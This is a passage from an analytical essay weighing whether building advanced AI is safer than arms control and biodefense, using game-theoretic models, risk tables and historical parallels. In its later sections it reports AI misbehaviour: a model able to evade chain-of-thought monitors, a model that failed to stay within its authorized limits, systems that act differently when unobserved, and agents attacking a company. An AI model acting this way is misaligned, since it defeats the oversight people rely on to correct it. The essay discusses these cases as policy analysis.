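| Stag hunt, Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

If the payoffs in the first three columns are *a*, *b* and *c*, the required confidence is *c*/(*a* − *b* + *c*). In the last row, it is 1/(10 − 2 + 1), or one-ninth. The percentages show that two rivals can cooperate while remaining quite suspicious, provided a race would be bad enough for both. Their exact values mean little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their payoffs to matter.

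Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Mutual restraint and racing alone are then both worth 3, so a side that has any doubt about its rival should still race. They get a stag hunt only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which they justify by the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety work and less danger of war. A pessimist who doubts that cooperation would bring those benefits can therefore reject this last step and keep racing.

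*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a more precise test with a model that sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. One case is a race between two evenly matched states that know fairly well what building superintelligence requires, where the loser gets nothing. By the paper's formulas, each state will match the other's pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It will pause while the other races only if the ratio is at least 8.9. Between these ratios, the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best by doing what the other does.

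A large lead changes the result. If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will always pause if the other does, but the trailing state will do so only if the ratio is about 3.6 or more. Most people would put the ratio for human extinction far above that. It is harder to know whether governments believe the risk is 15 percent, and a leader who thinks it is 1 percent has much less reason to pause.

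### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

An AI that gave one state a decisive advantage would have to overcome other states' nuclear deterrents. A rival that expected this might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow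 their own government.

The necessity argument favors building risky AI partly because the AI is meant to make nuclear war less likely. But if states race to build it, they may cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. If the United States cares only about its own survival and regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control, it will build. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would reverse the choice, even if the government cared no more about humanity than before.

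Racing can also cause a rival to start racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and that researchers still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China's public statements and behavior still do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that China may start trying if American officials keep saying that a race is under way. This evidence is about governments, however, and companies may be racing each other even if their governments are not.

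A defender who wants AI only for vaccines and peacekeeping can reject the assumption that AI would give a decisive military advantage. Most of Katzke and Futerman's argument then no longer applies. But the defender also loses a common reason for haste, that a rival who finished first could dominate everyone else.

### Linking the two estimates

In the earlier worked example, AI had a 6 percent risk of catastrophe that did not depend on the chance of political success. Suppose instead that the risk is 3 percent if coordination on safety works and 15 percent if it fails. The average risk is then 6 percent if coordination has a 75 percent chance of working. As before, if humanity survives the AI, a 2 percent risk from other dangers remains.

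| Chance of coordination on AI | Risk from AI | Total risk on the AI route |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 12% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 9% | 10.8% |
| 75% | 6% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 3% | 4.9% |

Doing nothing carries a 10 percent risk. Someone who says that coordination will fail must use the first row, where the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.98, or 16.7 percent, so building AI is much worse than doing nothing. If treaties and biodefense have no chance, AI is better than doing nothing only if its own risk is below about 8.2 percent, which requires at least a 57 percent chance of coordination on AI. A defender can still believe this, but has to explain why states and companies that always fail to cooperate on treaties and biodefense would probably cooperate on AI.

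Suppose coordination on AI and coordination on weapons and biodefense always succeed or fail together. If they succeed, the political route leaves a risk of 4 percent and the AI route leaves 4.9 percent. If they fail, doing nothing leaves 10 percent and the AI route leaves 16.7 percent. On these numbers, the AI route is worse in both cases. It can be better only if coordination on AI sometimes succeeds when the other kind fails.

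The link also weakens the plan of trying politics first and keeping AI in reserve, because people would turn to AI after politics had failed, and that failure is a reason to trust AI less. Suppose politics has a 20 percent chance of success, and whenever it succeeds, coordination on AI would have worked too. If AI's overall chance of success is 75 percent, it falls to about 69 percent once politics has failed. The total risk with AI after ten years of waiting is then about 9.5 percent, compared with 8.8 percent in the earlier calculation.

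The figures of 3 and 15 percent are invented, and the conclusion depends mostly on the gap between them. If poor coordination raised AI's risk only from 5 to 7 percent, AI would still be better than doing nothing, even if coordination failed completely. So a defender can answer the critics by showing either that coordination on AI is easier or that AI's safety depends less on coordination.

### A small number of developers

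Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI, whereas disarmament depends on nine nuclear states and pandemic preparedness on nearly every government. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) suggests that people too readily assume these companies could not agree to stop. Grace names four leaders who have warned of AI's dangers while building it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asks whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really be unable to work out the details or bring in the other people they needed. China's leader would be one of those people, and she asks what would prevent them from talking to him or offering him something he wants.

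Grace's questions are useful because "arms race" can become an excuse for not trying. But her post does not answer them, and some of the answers are discouraging. The four leaders depend on investors who expect a return, and other companies might take their customers during a pause. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects could not pay for the largest systems today, though more could if computing became cheaper.

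The small number of AI developers makes coordination on AI more likely than a worldwide biodefense program, and this is probably the defender's best reason for giving the two different odds. But if a few people could agree on safety standards, they could probably also agree to wait, which would restore the option of building the same AI later with less risk. A defender who accepts Grace's optimism therefore cannot also dismiss a pause as hopeless.

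### Safety from a leader acting alone

Another possible answer is that the leading developer could make AI safe without anyone else's agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down for safety when it mattered most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this works only if the lead is large compared with the enmity between rivals.

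A lead in AI may be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that copying a leading system can be cheaper than advancing beyond it, and that a rival can also steal one. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first and the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current administration makes safety a priority.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a real test of whether one company can restrain itself. The original version of its safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed this commitment from version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition"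 and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is what the race model predicts for a leader with a narrow lead, and it supports the critics. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as Axios reported, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

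The episode is also compatible with a stag hunt. A company that drops a promise to stop alone has not refused to stop together with its rivals, and by Goodin's principle what matters is whether it would stop if they were willing to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for published risk reports and outside reviews, and includes recommendations for the whole industry. These measures burden a company far less than a pause would, so they show that some safety work can continue under competition, but not that the most demanding part would.

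Voluntary policies can also make joint rules easier to adopt. GovAI notes that such policies helped lay the basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A single company may therefore contribute to coordination even when it cannot maintain its own restraint.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Defenders can also point out that advanced AI depends on specialized chips in large data centers, which are easier to find than a hidden pathogen laboratory. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests this balance is easiest to achieve when a technology is not spread throughout the economy and inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones.

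AI in general does badly on both counts, because armies and ordinary businesses use much the same systems. Katzke and Futerman therefore propose limiting only projects to build superintelligence. These projects would currently need very large data centers, which satellites can see, and states could keep their military computers elsewhere. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would provide further checks. These checks do not have to be perfect in a stag hunt, because a state that trusts its rival gains nothing by cheating. Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

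Much of this system does not exist yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. Their research agenda lists about 400 open questions, including how governments could monitor even the chips they know about. Inspection may also get harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman accept that such advances would make control more difficult.

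Counting chips would also help inspectors check whether a state had stopped training very large systems, but not whether a company had tested a system carefully or acted on the results. So if cooperation on AI is achievable because chips can be counted, a pause is more achievable than a safe race.

States might slow each other down without any agreement, by threatening to sabotage a rival's most advanced projects. This needs very little trust, so the critics' reply applies to it only in part. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to work only for a time, and if computer sabotage became too difficult, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data center. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war under such a system high.

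Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research, a more modest kind of cooperation, could succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail, because it would improve the chance that whoever finished first knew how to control the system. Rivals could share such research without inspecting each other or giving up the race. It would help most if accidents came mainly from ignorance, and less if developers knew how to prevent them but were in too much of a hurry.

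### What AI's benefits need from politics

The analysis so far assumes that the AI route would lower other dangers from 10 percent to 2 percent, but that reduction also depends on governments. A vaccine designed by AI would still need trials, factories and funding for stockpiles, and a government that has neglected biodefense could neglect the vaccine too.

AI might make these steps cheaper. If it cut the price of a vaccine by 90 percent, a foundation or a small group of countries could buy what only a large government can afford now. The AI route could then succeed with less political support than biodefense needs today. But cheaper vaccines may not require superintelligence, and even with a better design, someone must still be willing to pay for a vaccine against a disease that has not yet appeared.

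In the example, with a 6 percent risk from AI, the AI route is better than doing nothing only if it lowers the risk from other dangers to below about 4.3 percent. If governments used AI's discoveries so badly that this other risk remained at 6 percent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.94 × 0.94, or about 11.6 percent. If good coordination on safety reduced the risk from AI to 3 percent, the AI route could still break even with the other risk as high as 7.2 percent.

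AI can also increase the biological danger it is supposed to lower. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release highly capable systems openly, which could help malicious people develop biological weapons. They doubt that faster work on defenses would solve the problem, because such weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. A defense has to reach millions of people to stop a pathogen that a single group can release. Developers can limit this danger by keeping powerful systems closed and refusing dangerous requests, but one capable open system could undo much of that protection, so limiting the danger also requires cooperation.

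If AI doubled the other dangers for ten years before the new defenses were ready, the total risk on the AI route would rise from 7.9 percent to about 8.8 percent. The AI route would still be better than doing nothing, but by a much smaller margin.

AI's benefits in reducing the risk of nuclear war depend even more on agreements between states. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control treaties, reduce misjudgments in a crisis and let states bind themselves to promises. They also warn that AI might find hidden submarines or missile launchers, or that governments might let it make launch decisions, either of which could make a crisis more dangerous. A state can automate its own weapons without a rival's agreement, but it can use AI as a treaty inspector only if a rival has signed the treaty, lets the system in and trusts its findings.

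## Judging technical and political options by the same standard

Defenders of the AI route often compare an AI system that works as intended with a treaty that fails as earlier ones have. This is asymmetric realism, which means judging political options by how they are likely to go and technical options by how they could go. Both descriptions may be accurate. A well-built AI might design vaccines in days, and governments may well go on neglecting biodefense. But comparing what a design could achieve with a forecast of what governments will do does not show which route is better.

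The earlier worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose governments have a 15 percent chance of enacting the example's political program, which would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent, and AI still carries a 6 percent risk.

| Total existential risk | If the route works as designed | As the route is likely to go |
|---|---|---|
| AI route | 2% | 7.9% |
| Political route | 4% | 9.1% |

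AI is ahead by 2 points if both routes work as designed, and by 1.2 points if both go as expected. Comparing AI as designed with politics as expected makes AI's lead look like 7.1 points. Correcting this bias leaves AI slightly ahead on these numbers, but giving a little more moral weight to imposed risk could cancel that lead. The expected figure for AI also has to account for the same doubts about cooperation as the figure for politics, which could raise it well above 7.9 percent.

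### Weinberg's technological fix

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave a classic argument for preferring technological fixes, his term for technical solutions to social problems. Weinberg, who directed the nuclear research center Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that a social problem exists because many people behave badly, so solving it means persuading many people to change. A technological fix needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt chose to pursue atomic energy, Weinberg wrote, organizing the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. An intrauterine device likewise needs a single decision, whereas contraceptive pills work only if a woman takes one every day.

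His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a technological fix for war. It gave leaders a strong reason to avoid a large war without making them any more tolerant. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he regarded the Manhattan Project as the model fix because it stopped an enemy while bypassing diplomacy.

Defenders of the AI route likewise hope for protection that does not depend on better politics. But the hydrogen bomb is an awkward precedent, because it greatly increased the danger of nuclear war, which they now want AI to remove. Weinberg saw part of this problem. He called the peace kept by the bomb "metastable", meaning it could hold for a while and then collapse, and proposed more technology to steady it, including civil defense. He accepted that technological fixes tend to replace one social problem with another,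 and concluded that technology could buy time for social change but would never replace it.

Weinberg also judged his technical options by their promise. He sympathized with people who wanted to save water but thought engineers could supply more of it with much less trouble. He predicted that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would be desalting seawater on many dry coasts, and that the water would eventually cost less than ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. He based this optimism on research still in progress, although his pessimism about people came from long experience. Engineers later built many large desalination plants, but few use nuclear power, and the water is still too expensive for most crops.

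By 1978, in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, he was more cautious. The United States had lowered its speed limit to 55 miles per hour to save oil, and he thought the new limit was probably also saving 10,000 lives a year. He disliked that it made trips longer. Still, a single political decision had changed how millions of people behaved, so political solutions, like technological ones, can start with a few decisions.

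Weinberg also expected technical safeguards to stop small groups from stealing nuclear material, but he thought people would have to invent political institutions to stop governments from acquiring nuclear weapons. The dangers in the necessity argument divide in much the same way. AI could plausibly help against a small group that releases a pathogen, whereas governments choose war.

### Three rules for technological fixes

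In 2008 the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a more careful test. They asked why research had done so much to prevent disease through vaccination but so little to improve the teaching of reading, and drew three rules from the comparison, which ASU News describes in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

The technology itself must provide most of the causal link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine meets this rule because it acts directly inside the body, so it can work even in a "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system like the American one. AI acts less directly on the virus because it can only help design the vaccine. Its link to preventing war is weaker still, since leaders can ignore its good advice. An AI could fully meet the rule for war only if it had the power to stop governments from fighting, which would make it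 especially dangerous.

People must also be able to judge the technology's effects by criteria that few dispute. Researchers can compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and could test an AI-designed vaccine in the same way. But nobody could count the wars AI had prevented, just as historians still disagree about how much the hydrogen bomb contributed to peace. The AI's own safety is also hard to judge, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently when it has more power or can tell that nobody is testing it.

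Finally, research is most likely to succeed when it improves a standardized technique that already works. Vaccine developers have had one for more than two centuries. AI developers have one for making systems more capable, which is to train larger networks with more data and computing power. They have no comparable technique for ensuring that a system far more capable than people will do what people want, and nobody has one for keeping peace between states.

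By these rules, AI does fairly well as a tool for designing vaccines and badly as a way to prevent war. The vaccine itself does best, and it belongs to the political route. Much of biodefense consists of technological fixes. For example, a filter in a ventilation system protects everyone in the building without requiring them to do anything. The main social problem in biodefense is getting someone to pay for it, so anyone who prefers technical solutions for Weinberg's reasons should be enthusiastic about it.

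The rules cannot prove that a technology will fail. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, argues that meeting the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with neither a body of theory to guide him nor a standard technique to improve. Almudi and colleagues would use the rules to screen out unpromising routes. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the scores are combined, for example by multiplying them, so that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. A technology that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then gets about 0.08, so impressive capabilities would not make up for having no reliable way to tell whether a system is safe.

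### Grace on effort and resignation

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace finds a similar double standard among people who fear AI. In her satirical dialogue, these people propose to build a perfectly good, godlike AI before someone else builds a bad one. When told this is extremely ambitious, they answer that it is important and that they are very smart. They give up after a decade and a half. When others then suggest stopping people from building dangerous AI, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they are not delusional.

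Grace complains that people work harder when they face a huge technical problem but give up when the problem is political. She says it is far from obvious that slowing AI would be much harder than the technical alternative, though she does not say that slowing AI would be easy. The technical alternative is to make a machine acceptably safe even though it could take over the world, and to do so before anyone builds an unsafe one.

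Unequal effort also makes past results misleading. If a thousand people have worked on a technical problem and ten on a political one, more progress on the technical problem does not show that it is easier.

Grace argues that people also underestimate how often societies hold back valuable technologies. Scientists in very different countries have barely pursued human cloning, although their governments never explicitly agreed to restrict it. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban may have been a terrible mistake, but it shows that restraint can last even when it means giving up a great deal.

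Restraint on AI can begin without a world treaty. Grace suggests that researchers could refuse certain projects, funders could move their money, and journals could limit what they publish. Governments that fear the same danger might also pass similar laws separately. She criticizes the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all, a standard people rarely apply to safety techniques that work only some of the time.

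Her examples may make restraint on AI look easier than it is. Cloning people offers little profit or military power, while AI companies expect large profits and a lot of influence. Restrictions might also bind careful developers and leave the work to careless ones. These are good reasons to estimate a lower chance of success for a slowdown, but not to leave it out of the comparison.

### The geoengineering parallel

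The debate about cooling the planet artificially is the closest detailed parallel. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen proposed research on putting sulfate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He agreed that cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but called efforts to do so "grossly unsuccessful" and the hope of decisive action "a pious wish". Global emissions rose by almost 30 percent between 1990 and 2005.

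The philosopher Stephen Gardiner examines the argument behind this proposal in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). A shortened version of the argument follows.

1. Cutting emissions is the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon.
2. People may therefore have to choose one day between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
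3. Both would be bad, but geoengineering would be less bad.
4. Geoengineering will be available then only if serious research starts now.
5. So serious research should start now.

Like proponents of the necessity argument, those who make this case for geoengineering research accept that a safer policy would be better, set it aside on political grounds, and turn to a risky technology. Gardiner objects that their pessimism is selective, since they assume that emission cuts, adaptation, alternative energy and compensation for victims all have no realistic chance of political success. If politics is really that bad, he asks, why would a program of modest geoengineering research have better prospects?

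Gardiner finds it naive to claim, as some enthusiasts do, that geoengineering is administratively simple because one country or company could do it alone. Other countries would not stand aside while somebody changed their climate, and they would have to agree on how much cooling to allow and who was liable for the damage. Geoengineering seems to need less politics only because its supporters have left out these negotiations. It is similarly misleading to treat advanced AI as politically simple because one company could build it alone, since other states may feel threatened by the result.

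The particles would also fall out of the atmosphere quickly, while much of the carbon dioxide would remain. Stopping would bring rapid warming, so governments might have to keep replenishing the particles for decades or even centuries. People who chose geoengineering because they distrusted political institutions would then need very reliable ones. Weinberg reached a similar conclusion about nuclear power, for which he wanted institutions as durable as those that have maintained Dutch dikes for about 1,000 years. People may need equally durable oversight to keep control of advanced AI.

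Gardiner also worries that geoengineering research could weaken efforts to cut emissions and so help cause the emergency it is meant to address. Politicians who expect AI to defeat pandemics could likewise see less reason to fund biodefense, which would make AI look more necessary.

To show what is wrong with the form of the argument, he applies it to a family. Climate chaos may one day force the family to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Fighting would be less bad, but only a family that had prepared could fight. By the same reasoning, the parents should start training their children for combat now. Most people would think that the parents should first help to prevent the chaos, even if fighting would be the lesser evil once the chaos came.

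The parallel is imperfect. Crutzen asked for research before any decision to use the technology, whereas defenders of the AI route want to build the dangerous system, so they have more to justify. On the other hand, sulfate particles would not remove carbon dioxide from the air or stop the oceans from acidifying, while a successful AI might remove some of the causes of pandemics and war.

Climate policy also offers support for technical optimism. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* describes the case for concentrating on technology, which is that every country will want clean energy if it becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, so governments need not fight over who bears the burden. Solar power did become far cheaper after Gardiner wrote, partly because governments had subsidized it. But experts were not good at predicting which technology would succeed.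 Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* discusses Sarewitz and Nelson's view that removing carbon dioxide from the air fitted their rules better than research on low-emission energy did. Years later, Herman and Sovacool (2024) still found a gap between expectations for carbon removal and its performance. A wrong guess about the safety of AI could be impossible to correct, unlike one about air capture, which wastes money and time.

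### A like-for-like comparison

The table describes each route in the same terms, with arms control and biodefense listed separately.

| | AI route | Arms control | Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | An AI that people can control and that helps to end pandemics and prevent wars | Deep, verified and lasting cuts in nuclear and biological weapons | Early detection, clean air, and masks and vaccines for everyone |
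| Likely result | Very capable systems with incomplete safeguards, and discoveries that governments use unevenly | Hotlines, launch warnings and occasional limits that may expire | Useful parts of the program, mostly in richer countries |
| Effort so far | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly to make AI more capable | Decades of diplomacy, but few active negotiations in 2026 | Nearly $3 billion committed to the Pandemic Fund, plus national budgets |
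| Rate of progress | Fast for capability, mixed for safety | Recently backwards between the largest nuclear powers | Slow, with surges after crises and losses between them |
| Who must consent | One company to build it, but rivals and several states to make it safe | Rival governments, and often their legislatures | One government or building owner for many measures |

Asymmetric realism means applying the top row to AI and the second row to everything else. The bottom row also involves a less obvious moral question. A treaty's need for wide agreement is a practical weakness, but it gives a say to more of the affected people than a company does when it builds AI alone.

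### Are technical prospects really better?

Technical and political options can merit different levels of optimism even when judged by the same standard. A defender could say that technical work deserves more optimism because it needs fewer people's agreement and has a better recent record. Researchers who find a better training method can use it without winning an election. They also keep what they have learned, whereas a new government can abandon a treaty or cancel a vaccine program.

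AI's record on capability is impressive. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people can solve every environment in its ARC-AGI-3 test, which measures how well AI handles unfamiliar interactive problems. The best AI score was about 0.5 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup. This progress makes it more believable that AI will be able to design vaccines, but it doesn't show that anyone can control the systems that do so.

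Technical safety has also had successes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems could do some technical safety research. An alignment failure occurs when an AI behaves against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving or flattering users, or by giving in to tricks designed to defeat its safety training. The automated researchers proposed training methods and data meant to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities.

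The automated researchers significantly reduced all ten of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting with human ideas did not improve their results. This is good evidence for the defender, since safety research that AI can do may grow as quickly as AI itself.

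As the paper's title indicates, the result is limited to failures that researchers had already described well enough to measure with public benchmarks. The study therefore began with problems that meet Sarewitz and Nelson's requirement of clear criteria, but the most feared failures may not meet it. A system that hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them would be hard to measure in advance. Success with a model 4.7 times larger also does not show what would work on a superintelligence.

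Reducing a failure is also different from eliminating it. Weinberg used an estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. That means one meltdown every 200 years with 100 reactors, which he thought acceptable, but one every two years with 10,000. AI companies may run millions of copies of a system, so a failure rate that looks low in testing could still be too high in use.

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. This established safety method became less dependable in 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models.

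OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which the company told the model to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and judged it less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So the model's behavior may have improved while one of the main ways of checking it got worse. The improvement isn't worth that loss if the danger is a system that behaves well only because it has learned what testers look for.

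The problem is partly political too. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend this design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industrywide standard. If companies do not agree to keep reasoning readable, safety researchers can lose a technique that already works, which weakens the claim that technical progress is harder to reverse than political progress.

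Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. A defender can fairly point out that one company found a problem and held back without a treaty. But the decision suggests that OpenAI could make the model more capable before it could make it reliably obedient. Past gains in capability are not evidence that safety will improve too, so someone who expects AI to be both powerful and safe needs separate evidence for each.

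### Ideal treaties and realistic AI

Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake. They may judge AI by its accidents while assuming that a treaty would work as written, with every state signing, inspectors finding every hidden data center, and governments never misusing their new powers. In the worked example, comparing an enacted political program with AI's likely performance makes AI look 3.9 points worse, although AI is 1.2 points better when both are judged by their likely performance.

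Weinberg warned in 1978 that social remedies, like technological ones, have unforeseen harmful side effects, and gave the suffering that followed Marxist revolutions as an extreme example. Rules on AI could have side effects too. Inspectors might need intrusive powers over ordinary computing, and officials might keep a restriction long after the danger had passed. The long ban on strep vaccine trials gives critics reason to take the second possibility seriously.

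Critics also assume away much of the difficulty when they say that a treaty would work if governments really tried, as do defenders of AI when they say that safety research would succeed if companies gave it enough time and money. In a fair comparison, either both sides can assume a much greater effort or neither can.

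## Crises and sudden changes in what is politically possible

The pessimism behind the necessity argument comes mostly from assuming that governments will keep neglecting biodefense and arms control because they have neglected them so far. Forecasts like this are right in most years, but political change often comes in bursts. A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which governments can adopt a measure that was politically infeasible before. If these windows open often enough, a program with no chance in this year's budget may still have a fair chance of being adopted before advanced AI would provide any protection.

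### How windows open

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government in the late 1970s to learn why Congress took up some subjects and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a new policy usually needs a problem that officials take seriously, a worked-out proposal, and political conditions that favor action, at the same time. Each develops largely on its own. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody worries about the problem, and an election may bring in leaders who are willing to act but have no proposal ready. When all three are present, a window for new policy opens, but it tends to close quickly because attention shifts or officials feel they have done enough.

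Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why so little happens between policy windows. A small circle of officials, companies and experts often controls policy on a subject, helped by the subject's good public image. Policy stays much the same until critics spoil that image and take the matter to courts or other committees. American nuclear power lost its support this way, and orders for new reactors had almost stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In later work on federal budgets, they found many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, with fewer moderate changes than in a bell curve. A forecaster who predicts little change will therefore nearly always be right, but will occasionally miss an enormous change.

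Disasters can draw attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which are sudden and rare, do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended about fifteen years of deadlock by passing an oil spill law in August 1990. But Birkland found that hurricanes did less than earthquakes to get Congress discussing prevention. Scientists and engineers were ready to press for earthquake safety, but no comparable group was pressing for hurricane safety.

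Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) explains why even close observers miss some of the largest political changes. People who dislike a government may hide their views until enough others speak out. In a version of his example, ten people will protest once 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 others are protesting. The first protests alone, and nobody follows. But if the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one other protester, she joins, which brings in the third, and so on until nine are protesting. An observer could hardly have noticed the difference beforehand. After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, three-quarters of East Germans polled said the revolution had completely surprised them.

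Politicians or AI executives who privately favor limits on AI could be in a similar position. Others could also privately oppose limits they publicly support, and we can't infer from silence that a majority is waiting to speak.

### Duties to bring a measure within reach

The philosopher Pablo Gilabert argues that people can have dynamic duties, which are duties to change their circumstances so that a good outcome becomes achievable, or more achievable. A coastal town with one narrow road cannot evacuate everyone tonight, so it has no duty to do so, but it may have a duty to build a second road. Similarly, if a biodefense program has no chance of passing the current legislature, its supporters may have a duty to draft the bill, train staff and persuade voters. People can have such a duty even if they didn't cause the problem, although the burden involved and the chance of success limit how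 much they have to do.

Wiens doubts that anything becomes feasible in this way. If people could reach an outcome through a long series of steps, he says, it was feasible all along. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) answers with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support for it rose from 12.6 percent in 1988 to 54.9 percent in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. Part of the rise came from younger generations replacing older ones, which campaigners could not speed up. Silva concludes that legalization was barely feasible in the 1980s and highly feasible by the 2010s. This disagreement matters less for the necessity argument than the fact that adoption can be far less likely within one year than within twenty.

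David Miller worries that whoever takes the first step in a long-term plan cannot know whether later generations will take the rest. Silva accepts this for plans that span centuries but not for those that take a few decades. He suggests sunrise laws, which legislators pass now but take effect years later, when present opponents have less to lose. These laws work best where a later legislature cannot easily repeal them.

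A law could also take effect only when a defined emergency occurs. Congress could pass a law today that would release money for vaccines after a certain kind of outbreak, or one that would halt the training of similar systems after a certain kind of AI accident. Supporters would then need only one opportunity to pass the law, before the emergency, when there is time to argue about the details.

### Crises that led to action

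In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they signed an agreement to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on how to inspect for underground tests. The crisis made the leaders more willing to accept a treaty that left underground tests out, though it did not settle the dispute over inspections.

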